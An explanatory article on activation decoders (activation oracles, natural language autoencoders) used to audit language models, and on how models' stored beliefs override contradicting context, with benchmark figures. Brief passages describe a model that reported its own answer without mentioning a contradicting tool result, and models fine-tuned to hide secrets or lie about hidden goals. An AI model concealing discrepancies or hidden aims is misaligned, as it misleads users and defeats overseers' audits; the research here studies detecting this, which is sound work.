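# When an activation decoder answers from its own knowledge instead of the model it reads

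## How a language model can read another model's activations

An activation decoder is a language model that takes in another language model's internal states and describes them, or answers questions about them, in ordinary words. Researchers have built such decoders since early 2024, mainly for auditing. A model may pick up a fact, a habit or an aim in training that its visible answers never show, and a description of its internal states might reveal it. But the decoder also has a large store of its own knowledge, so a fact it names may come from either the decoder or the model under inspection (the target model), and the output looks the same in both cases.

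### Weights, activations and adapters

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes how probable each possible next token is. It does this with billions of numbers called weights, which are adjusted during training and then stay fixed. The weights form a stack of layers, usually a few dozen. The model first converts each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. Each layer then adds to that vector, first using attention to bring in information from earlier tokens and then using a small network that works on each position separately. After the last layer, another set of weights turns the final vector into probabilities for the next token.

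An activation is the vector a model computes at one layer and one token position. Because the model's weights are the same in every conversation, anything it infers about a particular text has to pass through its activations, which are computed anew for each text.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller, chosen set of texts. It can teach the model a tone, a skill, invented facts or a secret. Much of the research uses a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that takes fewer computing resources. Where the original model multiplies by a weight matrix W, the adapted model multiplies by W + BA. Training changes only B and A, two thin matrices that hold far fewer numbers than W. Switching the adapter off restores the original model.

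A language model answers questions using parametric knowledge, which training has stored in its weights, and context, which is the input it reads when answering. If a user asks a chatbot which day of the week the Louvre closes, it will probably answer Tuesday, because its training text contained that fact many times. If the user first pastes in a notice from the museum that it will close on Thursday instead this week, the context contradicts what is stored in the weights. This is called a knowledge conflict. An activation fed into a decoder is also context, though in an unusual format, and it can conflict with the decoder's parametric knowledge in the same way.

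### Decoders without training

Early decoders needed no training at all. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, set out a procedure in four steps:

1. Run the target on some text and keep the activation at a chosen layer and token.
2. If necessary, transform that vector, for instance when it has to fit a model of another size.
3. Run the decoder, which may be the same model, on a second prompt that contains a placeholder, up to a chosen layer.
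4. Overwrite the vector at the placeholder with the one from the target and let the computation run on.

The second prompt determines what the decoder writes. The prompt used to decode an activation at the word "CEO" contained a few words, each written twice, and then the placeholder, so that the model would continue the pattern and write out whatever the vector stood for. A prompt for a description was used to decode the last token of "Alexander the Great" at successive layers. The decoder produced Great Britain at the earliest layers, then the Great Depression, and only later Alexander.

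Moving the vector into a fresh prompt prevents the original text from adding anything more to it, but the decoder's weights still act on it. Ghandeharioun and colleagues themselves noted that the computation after the patch can add information to the vector, so a successful answer does not guarantee that the vector originally held all the information in that answer.

Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024) developed a similar method, *SelfIE*, at about the same time, and the same difficulty is easier to see in it. Their prompt asks a model to summarise a message, but has five placeholders where the message would be. At an early layer, they overwrote each placeholder with the activation. They hypothesised that vectors at different layers share a common format, because each layer adds to a running total, and that a vector from a late layer therefore still makes sense when inserted at an earlier one.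 The model then writes its summary token by token, but language models tend to keep writing, so the summary may contain more than the activation did. If it reads "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", the activation may have held the whole statement, or it may have held only the mountain, and the model added the rest because such text commonly follows the name.

To separate the two, Chen and colleagues computed a relevancy score for each word of the summary:

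score = P(word | prompt, earlier words, activation) − P(word | prompt, earlier words)

A word that the decoder would have written after "Mount Everest" even without the activation scores near zero, so the score helps detect padding. But it measures whether a word depends on the activation, not where the fact behind the word is stored. If the activation contains only "Mount Everest" and the decoder, asked for the country, answers "Nepal", then "Nepal" gets a high score even though the geography came from the decoder's weights.

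### Decoders that learn from questions and answers

A language model that has not been trained to read activations gives erratic answers, because it has never processed a vector from a middle layer in place of an ordinary token. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, presents fine-tuning as the remedy. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) introduced this method in *LatentQA*, basing it on systems that learn to answer questions about images. They gave the target model an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, followed by a user's message. They then paired the resulting activations with questions and answers about how the model would behave, 16,732 pairs in all. The decoder starts as a copy of the target. It receives activations from the target's layer 15 at its own lowest layer, and training raises the probability it gives to the correct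 answer.

Pan and colleagues withheld the instruction's activations in part of the data, so that the decoder had to work from the traces the instruction had left in the activations of later tokens. Otherwise, the decoder could simply recover the words "talk like a pirate" and answer from those.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, widened this recipe to many tasks and gave the result its name. An activation oracle is a decoder fine-tuned on varied tasks so that a user can put any question to it about any activation. Its prompt is ordinary text with question marks as placeholders, one for each activation, for example: "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?" The oracle processes this through its first two layers. Then, at each placeholder, the following happens:

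h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

Here h is the oracle's own activation at the placeholder, and v is the activation from the target. The bars mean the length of a vector, so v/‖v‖ has the same direction as v but length one. Multiplying by ‖h‖ gives it the same length as h. The sum h′ replaces h, and the oracle's remaining layers process it. Because of this scaling, vectors from different layers, or differences between two activations, are all added at the same strength without any tuning.

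Pan and colleagues overwrote h instead of adding to it. When Karvonen and colleagues tried that at the layer they wanted to use, the activations grew 100,000-fold during training. Adding fixed the problem, but half of the input at each placeholder, measured by vector length, is still the oracle's own activation for a question mark.

Training uses about a million examples of three kinds:

- Questions about a system prompt, the instruction that a developer places ahead of a conversation. These are 64,000 examples from the data of Pan and colleagues, such as a question about the assistant's tone.
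- Yes-or-no classification, with 336,000 examples from seven existing data sets. The questions concern matters like sentiment, verb tense, or whether a statement is true.
- Context prediction, with 600,000 examples. The oracle sees activations from a stretch of text and has to write the tokens that came just before or just after. Nobody needs to label anything, so the supply is practically unlimited.

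The correct answers here come from the text or from a data set's labels, not from a measurement of what the target had stored or concluded, because no such measurement exists at this scale. An oracle can therefore answer a true-or-false question correctly in two ways. It can read the target's own judgment from the activation, or it can identify the statement the target was reading and use its own knowledge to decide whether that statement is true. As long as the target and the oracle have the same knowledge, both methods give the same answer and training rewards them equally.

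In the second route, a case of text inversion, the decoder recovers the words the target was reading and answers from those words alone. Karvonen and colleagues knew of the problem and made two thirds of the classification examples single activations, from which the full text is harder to recover. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) had another model cut the target's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second half that the first half's activations might answer but its words should not. This new data raised the oracle's score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.310, where zero is chance. With activations from five neighbouring layers, text the target had written itself and an injection twice as strong, the score reached 0.435, though they still call the gains in capability marginal. They guess that a stronger injection helps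 because a language model rarely lets a single token decide a whole answer, and "language model priors can be hard to overcome".

### Natural language autoencoders

All these trained decoders need questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, did without them. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) is a pair of models. The verbalizer receives an activation h in place of one token of a fixed prompt and writes a description z, at most about 500 tokens long. The reconstructor sees only that description and has to produce the activation again. The two train together to make the reconstruction loss small:

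L = E ‖h − AR(z)‖²

AR(z) is the reconstructor's output, and E is the average over many activations and many sampled descriptions. The reconstructor is trained by ordinary regression. The verbalizer is trained by reinforcement learning. It writes several descriptions of the same activation and receives more reward for those that let the reconstructor reproduce the activation more closely. The share of variance explained measures progress. It is 0 for a reconstructor that always returns the average activation and 1 for a perfect one.

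The loss doesn't require z to be readable or even to be about anything. When this training started from plain copies of the target model, they wrote nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trained the verbalizer and reconstructor on written summaries first. They cut passages of text at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 list the features a language model would be "thinking about" at the cut. The verbalizer learned to write that list from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the list. This alone brought the variance explained to between 0.3 and 0.4. Joint training then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8, with a penalty that kept the verbalizer close to its earlier way of writing. An NLA thus learns what kind of text to write from another model's guesses about what a reader of the passage would have in mind, and Anthropic's researchers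 concede that this introduces biases they did not study carefully.

A small example shows what the method can yield. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a simple arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and asked it to use a code execution tool, which they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. The NLA's descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and had gone back to that number afterwards, and a separate method that traces causes inside the network agreed. (The target, in other words, had kept its own answer against its context, which is the same thing one has to fear from a decoder.)

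An NLA receives no question, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider an advantage. Someone who asks an oracle whether the target identified the user as Russian has already suggested an answer, whereas an NLA that mentions Russian does so unprompted. However, the loss allows a description to contain false details as long as the rest of it lets the reconstructor reconstruct the activation. NLA descriptions do contain confabulations, which are fluent and specific statements that nothing in the activation supports.

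### Why the decoder is usually a copy of the target

Most decoders are closely related to the models they read. Pan and colleagues always started the decoder as a copy of the target. Karvonen and colleagues trained each oracle on activations from one base model, then applied it, with no further training, to fine-tuned versions of that model. "Base model" here means the model before the change being studied, and it is often a finished chat assistant. During training, the oracle and the base model shared one set of weights in memory. The software switched the oracle's adapter off to collect an activation and on again to answer the question. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), which tests ways of catching models that lie about hidden goals, the target is a base model with one adapter and the decoder is the same base model with another.

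One reason for this is convenience, since a single oracle works for every altered version of a model, including versions that do not exist yet. The other reason is that unrelated models encode things differently. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, trained a Ministral decoder on activations from a Llama model. It never named a country's currency correctly, whereas a Llama decoder had done so 79 percent of the time. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) had more success with a learned adapter that translates between families, which let a single Qwen decoder read Llama and Gemma models. Decoders from the target's own family were still generally better.

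Training the decoder on the altered model instead can make it less accurate. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) tried this with models that hint at a secret word but must not say it. In the clearest of their settings, an oracle trained on the unaltered model named the word 94 percent of the time, while one trained on a model with that same secret named it only 35 percent of the time. In an audit of a model with a hidden goal, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead started their NLA from the altered model itself. That closes the gap in knowledge between decoder and target, but the NLA's own weights then also contain traces of what the auditors are looking for, so it is again unclear whether its answers come from those weights or from the activations it reads.

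In the usual arrangement, the decoder starts with nearly all the knowledge in the target's weights, except what the alteration added. The two will therefore agree on common knowledge, and an auditor can learn little from a correct answer about where it came from. Li and colleagues define privileged information as information that one can get from a model's internal states but not from its input text or by prompting it. They ask whether a decoder's description conveys any of this information or only the decoder's own parametric knowledge. Anthropic gives a similar warning in a plain-language account of activation oracles. A target's activations may contain several clues about a user even though the target never inferred that the user is Irish. The oracle might make that inference itself and report it.

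Altering the model can reveal whether an answer comes from its activations or from the decoder's own knowledge. Suppose a laboratory fine-tunes a model on thousands of invented travel guides and news items saying that the Louvre closes on Thursdays. This technique, called synthetic document fine-tuning, requires new documents and a new training run for every fact (*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, 2026). The altered model now repeats the implanted falsehood when asked. An auditor has it read a sentence that mentions the museum but no weekday, collects the activations, injects them into an oracle trained on the unaltered model, and asks the oracle which day the museum closes.

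If the oracle answers Thursday, the activations very probably carried the falsehood, since nothing in the oracle's weights favours that day over the other wrong ones. Oracles do sometimes recover fine-tuned facts, though not reliably. An answer of Tuesday is much harder to interpret. The activations may have contained only the museum's name, and the oracle supplied the day from its own knowledge. They may have contained Thursday clearly enough for another tool to find it, but the oracle still answered from its own knowledge. Or the target may have learned only to say Thursday while still representing Tuesday internally, in which case the oracle read it correctly. The auditor can't tell from the answer alone which of the two models it describes.

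## What it means for a model's own belief to override its input

Only one of the three explanations for why the oracle answers Tuesday in the Louvre example is override. In that case, the activations contained Thursday, but the oracle still gave the day it had learned in training. Researchers first distinguished override from similar failures using ordinary text, where anyone can check what the input contains. In a text version of the example, a user shows a language model a one-line notice, "The Louvre closes on Thursdays", and asks which day the museum closes.

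### Four conditions

A model overrides its input if four things are true:

1. Without the notice, the model answers Tuesday.
2. The notice supports a different answer, Thursday.
3. The model can read Thursday from the notice.
4. With the notice, the model still answers Tuesday.

The first condition requires a belief, which for a language model means little more than giving the same answer however a user words the question. A model with no belief about the Louvre has to guess, so it might say Monday on one attempt and Tuesday on the next. If it happens to say Tuesday after seeing the notice, a single trial looks just like override. In a strict test for belief, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025, *Task Matters*) took questions with at least two defensible answers, proposed each answer to the model in several wordings, and kept a question only if the model always accepted the same answer and rejected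 the other. The rejection matters because models tend to agree with whatever a user proposes. Only 177 of more than 13,600 questions passed for OLMo 2 7B, a small open model, compared with 7,250 for GPT-5.2. Training can also leave several conflicting answers in the weights (Augenstein, 2026, *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*), so a model's first answer may not be the only one it holds.

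The second condition excludes cases where the model fills a gap in its input. If the notice lists ticket prices but no closing day, a model that answers Tuesday hasn't overridden anything. A text can also mention Thursday without saying that the museum closes then. "If the Louvre closed on Thursdays, the queues would be shorter" leaves the closing day open, so a model answering from the text alone should say that the text doesn't give one. Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2024), in *LLMs' Reading Comprehension Is Affected by Parametric Knowledge*, found that models including GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mixtral often fell back on their own knowledge with such hypothetical sentences, though they mostly kept to the text when it made a plain statement. This condition is the hardest to establish with an activation decoder, because nobody can tell by looking at a vector whether it encodes a day.

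A model may also have failed to take in the notice, perhaps because the day was in a table it could not parse. The third condition excludes this case, and there are two ways to check it. One is to keep the sentence but make it about something the model has no beliefs about. Basmov and colleagues gave models short statements about invented entities, such as that "the Zogloxians" fought for women's rights, and all the models answered questions about them almost perfectly. When the statements contradicted something the models knew, GPT-3.5 scored below 70 percent, and so did GPT-4 with one of two prompts. These statements were no harder to read, so the models' own knowledge must have caused most of the drop. For the Louvre, one would put the name of an invented museum in the notice and see whether the model now answers Thursday.

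The other check leaves the model's belief in place and asks the model only to copy. Sun and colleagues had Mistral 7B copy out the sentence that answered a question. It scored about the same whether the passage agreed with its belief (76.7 out of 100) or plausibly contradicted it (77.3). But when it had to choose the passage's answer from four options, its accuracy fell from 65.3 percent with agreeing passages to 28.5 percent with contradicting ones. Some of those wrong choices will have been neither the passage's answer nor the model's own, so override doesn't explain the whole drop. Still, the model could find the sentence that held the answer and then failed to answer from it.

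The fourth condition separates override from confabulation. If the model replies that the Louvre closes on the first Sunday of each month for restoration work, its answer matches neither the notice nor its earlier belief, so the error is a confabulation rather than an override.

A model that is only hiding what it read can also meet all four conditions. Suppose the museum fine-tuned its chatbot never to reveal changes to the opening hours. The chatbot reads the notice and registers Thursday as the closing day, but answers Tuesday because training rewarded that answer. Decoders trained on a model's secret may fail to report it for a similar reason. One way to detect the hiding is to request something that depends on the closing day without mentioning it, such as a plan for a week in Paris. A model that had overridden the notice might well send the visitor to the Louvre on Thursday, while one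 that was hiding the change might avoid that day, unless its training had taught it to hide the change there too.

A model is sometimes right to override its input. The notice could be a hoax, in which case a user would want the model to stick to Tuesday. This justification doesn't apply to a decoder, because the auditor wants to know what the target model represents, whether or not it is true.

### Swapping a name in a passage

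To measure override, researchers need many conflicts of the same form. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) generated them automatically in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*. Their program found questions whose answer was a person, date, number, organisation or place, and replaced every mention of that answer in the accompanying passage with a different answer of the same type, chosen at random from the data set. One altered passage said that the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917, but the model still answered Germany.

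The swaps sometimes made the passages less fluent or harder to interpret. Human graders judged 84 percent of the altered passages fluent, compared with 98 percent of the originals. They identified the intended answer in 82 percent of the altered passages and 91 percent of the originals. So in some test cases, the second condition was doubtful even for a careful human reader.

Longpre and colleagues kept only questions that the model had answered correctly with the original passage. They then asked each one again with the altered passage and sorted the answers into original, substitute and other. From the first two they computed the memorization ratio:

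M = original / (original + substitute)

Suppose 100 questions remain. With the altered passages, the model gives the original answer 20 times, the substitute 50 times and something else 30 times. The ratio is 20 / (20 + 50), or about 0.29. If the model had instead given the substitute 20 times and something else 60 times, the ratio would rise to 0.5, even though the model still gave the original answer 20 times. The ratio is therefore hard to interpret without the number of other answers.

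That number was large in the experiments. The researchers fine-tuned versions of T5, an older language model, to answer questions from a passage. Models trained on Natural Questions, a collection of questions people had typed into a search engine, kept the original answer up to 20 percent of the time, and those trained on questions about news articles kept it up to 75 percent of the time. Longpre and colleagues also read a sample of 40 other answers. In 19 of them, the model had invented something. Given a passage altered to say that "El Pollo Loco" means "Chile", one model answered "the oiled bird", though it had correctly answered "the crazy chicken" with the original passage. Three more were the original answer in a different form that the automatic scoring had missed, so the ratio also leaves out some overrides.

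A control experiment suggests that conflict causes only part of this confusion. When the program replaced a name with another name for the same thing, such as Saint Peter with Simon Peter, nothing in the passage contradicted the model's knowledge. The model still switched to some other answer at least 15 percent of the time.

The ratio also depends heavily on how a model was trained to read passages. In *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022) found that for a model given many passages at once during training, the ratio stayed below 3.6 percent on Natural Questions and below 8.5 percent on a set of trivia questions.

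### Asking first without the passage

A model that answers Tuesday when given "The Louvre closes on Tuesdays" may have learned the closing day in training or copied it from the passage. The filter used by Longpre and colleagues cannot separate the two, because the original passage contained the answer. If the model only copied, it will also copy Thursday from the altered passage, and the ratio counts this as context overriding knowledge, even though the model had no knowledge to override. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) similarly notes that the lowest ratios include questions whose original answers the model may never have learned.

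Counting only real conflicts can change the override rate substantially. In the example above, the model gave either the original or the substitute answer to 70 questions. Suppose that without any passage it gives the original answer to only 30 of them, and that these include all 20 questions where it gave the original answer despite the passage. The model then overrode the passage in 20 of 30 real conflicts, a rate of 67 percent instead of 29 percent.

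Errors in the model's knowledge also distort the count. For example, a model may wrongly believe that the Louvre closes on Mondays, but answer Tuesday when the original passage says Tuesday, and so pass the filter. If the altered passage says Thursday and the model answers Monday, it has overridden the passage. But because Monday matches neither passage, the answer is classed as "other" and left out of the ratio. Asking the question first without a passage would reveal the model's belief.

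The first question has to be asked in a separate conversation, however, because leaving the model's answer in view creates some of the resistance the test is meant to measure. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, asked recent models 450 questions, mostly about who directed or wrote something. When the models saw only a single contradicting sentence before the question, they rarely overrode it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the sentence's answer 99.1 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4 percent and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6 percent. In another version, the model's earlier answer stayed in the conversation, and the user then wrote that a new source disagreed. The rate fell to 85.1 percent for Claude and 84.0 percent for GPT-5.5.

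### Correcting wrong beliefs with real documents

Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024), in *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, built the first question into their method. They also reversed the usual pairing of a true belief with a false text by testing cases where the model was wrong and the document was right. When asked which disease Nikola Tesla contracted in 1873, for example, the model answered malaria, but the document gave the correct answer, cholera.

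They asked each question without a document and recorded the model's answer. They then discarded the questions it had answered correctly and those where its answer did not contradict the document, for instance because it was merely too broad. For Llama 2 7B, this left 6,916 of 12,836 items from Natural Questions. They asked these questions again with the document and checked whether the model corrected itself, kept its old answer or switched to a different wrong one.

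Across six sets of questions, the three main models kept the old answer in only 0.1 to 6.2 percent of cases. Llama 2 7B and Mixtral each corrected themselves about 77 percent of the time and gave a different wrong answer about 21 percent of the time. Many of these other wrong answers had little to do with belief. Of 100 that the researchers sorted by hand, 42 had the wrong format, 13 came from the wrong part of the document, and 12 came from misread tables.

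The figures are low partly because the scoring was careful. If a model answers "three" and the document says "3", a program that compares strings wrongly counts a conflict. If the model still answers "three" after reading the document, the program also wrongly counts it as keeping its own answer over the document's. To show the effect, Kortukov and colleagues reran Llama 2 7B with string comparison and no filtering, and the model seemed to keep its answer in 2.1 to 9.2 percent of cases, up from 0.4 to 3.4 percent.

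They attribute most of the difference from the earlier work to document quality, since a real text is coherent and a passage with a swapped name often isn't. But the beliefs also differed. A model that gets a fact wrong has probably seen it rarely in training, so its belief should be easy to correct. The figures are therefore weaker evidence about facts a model knows well, such as the Louvre's closing day.

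The remaining failures had something in common. For Llama 2 7B, the old answer also appeared somewhere in the document in 33 to 88 percent of the cases where the model kept it, but in only 5 to 28 percent of all conflicts. A notice of this kind would read: "The Louvre, which used to close on Tuesdays, now closes on Thursdays." Kortukov and colleagues call the effect parametric bias and tested it in both directions:

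- They blanked out the old answer where it appeared. The models kept it slightly less often, by at most 1.8 percentage points. They mostly did not become more accurate, though, and many of the affected answers turned into other mistakes. The researchers suspect that weak reading had caused some of the failures all along.
- They added the old answer after the document, behind the words "Unrelated text:". Llama 2 7B now kept it in 12.5 percent of cases on Natural Questions, up from 1.4, and Mixtral in 8.4 percent, up from 1.7.

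The second test would be more convincing with a comparison that added a wrong answer the model had never given. Without one, part of the increase may come from models that repeat any name of the right kind. Even so, the result makes the third condition harder to apply. A model that reads the longer notice and says Tuesday may have overridden the notice or copied the wrong day from it.

### Override as a matter of odds

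A model can read the notice, give it weight and still answer Tuesday. A small calculation illustrates how, though it makes no claim about what happens inside a network:

odds of own answer = prior odds / strength of the evidence

The prior odds are the probability the model gives its own answer without the notice, divided by the probability it gives the answer in the notice. The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely such a notice would be if the Louvre closed on Thursdays than if it closed on Tuesdays. This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given evidence, written for two competing answers.

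Suppose the model gives Tuesday a probability of 0.95 and Thursday 0.01, so the prior odds are 95 to 1 for Tuesday. If the notice favours Thursday by 20 to 1, the new odds are 95 / 20, or 4.75 to 1 for Tuesday. The model still answers Tuesday, so someone who sees only the answer would conclude that the notice had no effect, even though it cut the odds to a twentieth. A notice from the museum's own website might favour Thursday by 400 to 1. The odds would then be 400 / 95, or about 4.2 to 1 for Thursday, and the answer would change.

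Longpre and colleagues found something like this hidden movement. Even when a model kept its original answer, it was less confident than it had been with the original passage in 62 to 76 percent of cases. That fits the calculation, but the original passage had also confirmed the answer, so losing that support could explain part of the drop in confidence.

Better evidence for the general form comes from *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025). They showed Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 examples of someone answering yes-or-no questions in character, for instance as a psychopath, and measured how likely the model was to continue in that character. They also pushed the model's activations towards or away from the character. Their formula predicts the model's behaviour by adding the logarithm of the prior odds, a term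 for the examples and a term for the push. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying odds. On held-out data, the formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's behaviour. As in the calculation, behaviour changed little until the evidence outweighed the prior, then switched quickly. However, the formula was fitted to averages over many prompts and covers a choice between two options in matters of character, so it may do worse on a single question about a museum.

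In the same work, Bigelow and colleagues found that evidence adds up more slowly than the simple calculation assumes. The logarithm of its strength grew with N^(1−α), where N is the number of examples and α is a fitted number that slows the growth. By the simple calculation, two independent notices, each worth 20 to 1, should together be worth 20 × 20, or 400 to 1, and reverse the answer. If α were 0.5, they would be worth only about 69 to 1, and Tuesday would stay narrowly ahead.

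The calculation also treats a belief as a single probability, which doesn't measure how firmly the model holds it. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, explain the difference with coin tosses. Two observers start with no view of the coin. One sees one head in two tosses, the other sees twenty in forty, and both then expect heads next with probability 0.5. After one more head, the first observer's estimate rises to 0.6 and the second's only to about 0.51.

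They then gave nine models the results of 64 tosses, either listed one by one or summarized as counts, and measured how many new tosses each version was worth. For an ideal observer, both versions are worth 64. The list was worth between 20 and 53 tosses, depending on the model, and the summary between 9 and 151. When the models first wrote down the counts as part of their reasoning, both versions were worth between 58 and 67. By analogy, a list of the Louvre's closing dates over the past year and a sentence stating the rule might change a model's belief by very different amounts, even if they carried the same information.

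The task matters too, and the calculation doesn't account for it. Jeripity Venkata showed models the same kind of contradicting sentence with two different instructions. The models followed the document nearly 100 percent of the time when told to answer only from it, and between 6 and 71 percent of the time, depending on the model, when told to use their own knowledge.

The prior odds are easier to measure than the strength of the evidence. Researchers can estimate the prior odds by asking the question without the notice, and these odds tend to be higher for well-known facts. Researchers usually have to infer the strength of the evidence from how far the answer moved. The calculation can then describe an override, but it can't predict one unless they have first measured that strength on other questions.

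## How confidence, evidence and model size decide which source wins

The two inputs to the odds calculation are the model's confidence in its own answer and the strength of the contradicting text. Researchers have varied each input and counted how often the answer changes. Comparisons of small and large models have given conflicting results, probably because larger models tend to differ from smaller ones in both inputs.

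### Confidence in the model's own answer

*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) is a benchmark of 1,294 questions about drug dosages, sports records, news, dates, names and places, each with a document that contains the answer. The researchers asked six models every question without the document, then altered the answer in the document and asked again with it. They multiplied doses, records and news figures by factors from 0.1 to 10, and moved years by up to a century. They changed names and places in three steps, so that Bob Green might become Rob Greene, then Bilgorn Grevalle, then Blob Lawnface.

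When the models' own answer was right and the document was wrong, GPT-3.5 switched to the document's answer in 63 percent of cases, GPT-4o in 61, Llama 3 in 53, Gemini 1.5 in 49, Claude Sonnet in 40 and Claude Opus in 31. When only the document was right, the models kept their own wrong answers in just 4 to 7 percent of cases. They kept right answers more often than wrong ones, probably in part because models tend to be less confident when they are wrong. The wrong documents had been altered, and some were absurd, which also made them easier to reject.

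Wu and colleagues measured confidence as the average probability that a model gave to the tokens of its answer when it had no document. They could do this for GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3. In all six subjects, the higher that probability, the less often the model adopted the document's answer. The slopes ranged from −0.1 to −0.45. At the steepest slope, a model that gives its own answer a probability of 0.9 adopts the document's answer 36 percentage points less often than one that gives it 0.1. At the shallowest, the difference is 8 points. GPT-4 followed the document less, and its confidence made more difference, under a prompt that allowed it to use its judgment instead of keeping literally to the document.

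The fall is gradual, although the odds calculation predicts a sudden switch for any single question. We would expect this when averaging over many questions that each switch at a different point.

A model's confidence also contained information not reflected in its final answer. Wu and colleagues compared the probabilities of each model's answers with and without the document and kept the more probable one. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5 to 69.3 percent. The two sets of probabilities had very different distributions, so the researchers then compared percentiles instead of raw values, which raised accuracy to 75.4 percent. But GPT-4o now kept a wrong answer despite a correct document in 8.5 percent of cases, up from 2.1 percent.

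All of these models are now out of date. Jeripity Venkata tested newer ones on 450 questions, using the monthly Wikipedia page views of each question's subject as a stand-in for how often the fact appeared in a model's training data. He divided the questions into three equal groups by page views. The table shows the percentage of questions on which each model followed the contradicting sentence in the least-viewed and most-viewed groups.

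| Model | Sentence alone, obscure | Sentence alone, famous | Own answer given first, obscure | Own answer given first, famous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0 | 98.7 | 95.3 | 71.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3 | 98.7 | 94.6 | 71.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7 | 97.3 | 96.0 | 94.5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3 | 94.0 | 64.4 | 43.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7 | 72.0 | 84.6 | 53.8 |

When the models saw only the sentence, how famous the fact was made almost no difference, except for Llama. But when their own earlier answer was also in the conversation, four of the five followed the sentence 21 to 31 points less often for famous facts. Jeripity Venkata concludes that these are two different kinds of processing, and that confidence matters mainly once something has prompted the model to draw on its own knowledge. A simpler explanation is that a flat assertion outweighs even the strongest prior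 in the set, so differences between priors can't show up in the answers. Leaving the model's own answer in view strengthens the case against the assertion, making the two sides close enough for the prior to affect the result.

A weakness of the comparison is that many of the models' "own answers" about obscure films were presumably guesses, which are easy to displace. Without any text, the models answered only 40 to 62 percent of the questions correctly. Guessing clearly mattered for Llama. In a milder version, where the user only reminded the model of its earlier answer, Llama followed the sentence on 83 percent of the questions it had got wrong and 57 percent of those it had got right. The other four models showed no significant gap.

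### Persuasive texts and susceptible subjects

Token probabilities and page views are indirect measures of how far a text can move a model's answer. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* defines two scores that measure the movement itself. The persuasion score of a text c for a question q is

ψ(c, q) = Σₐ p(a | c, q) · log [ p(a | c, q) / p(a | q) ]

The sum runs over all possible answers a. The term p(a | c, q) is the probability of an answer after the model has read c, and p(a | q) is its probability averaged over all the texts in the test. A text that leaves the answers as they are on average scores zero. The susceptibility score of a question about some person, place or thing is the average persuasion score over all texts, weighted by how common each text is:

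χ(q) = Σ_c p(c) · ψ(c, q)

Suppose six equally common notices each name a different closing day, from Monday to Saturday. Asked about an invented museum, a model always answers with the day in the notice. Each day's probability is 1/6 on average across the notices, and rises to 1 when the notice names that day. Each notice therefore scores log 6, or about 1.79, and the museum's susceptibility is the same. If the model answers Tuesday for the Louvre whichever notice it reads, all the scores for the Louvre are zero. Unlike the memorization ratio, the scores also capture shifts in probability that leave the most likely answer unchanged.

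The researchers computed both scores for Pythia, a family of small open models from 2023, on 122 kinds of question, such as a country's official language. Each kind had 50 real subjects, 50 that GPT-4 had invented, and 600 short texts. For the Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), real subjects were significantly less susceptible than invented ones on 73 of the 122 kinds for open questions and on 61 for yes-or-no questions. The researchers suspect that the model knew little about the real subjects in the remaining kinds.

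They also counted how often a subject and its answer occurred within 50 words of each other in Pythia's training text. This count correlated only weakly with susceptibility (−0.23). Subjects that rarely appeared near their answers ranged from barely to highly susceptible, while those that did so very often were almost never highly susceptible. Familiarity therefore limits how far a text can move the answer, but doesn't determine how far a given text will move it.

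### Plausible and implausible contradictions

Whether a model adopts a claim from the text depends heavily on how plausible the claim is. In ClashEval, models adopted an altered answer less often the further it was from the true one. Sun and colleagues tested the effect of plausibility with whole passages. If a model answered that a boulder had carved the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, one passage might give a plausible alternative, such as the gravity of Mars, and another an implausible one, such as a dance party.

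They then told the models to ignore the passage and answer only from their own knowledge. GPT-5.2 gave its own answer 89.2 percent of the time when the passage agreed with it, 71.8 percent when the passage contradicted it implausibly, and 33.7 percent when the contradiction was plausible. The figures for the much smaller Mistral 7B were 62.6, 51.4 and 18.4 percent. A firmer prompt, saying that Mistral "MUST" rely exclusively on its own knowledge, raised its scores with every kind of passage, but the gap between agreeing passages and plausible contradictions stayed at 31 to 32 points.

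A model's own knowledge can also affect its answers when it is told to use only the passage. Under that instruction, GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower when the passage contradicted its knowledge with an implausible claim than when the passage agreed with it. An instruction can therefore change how much each source influences the answer, but in these tests it never eliminated the influence of either one.

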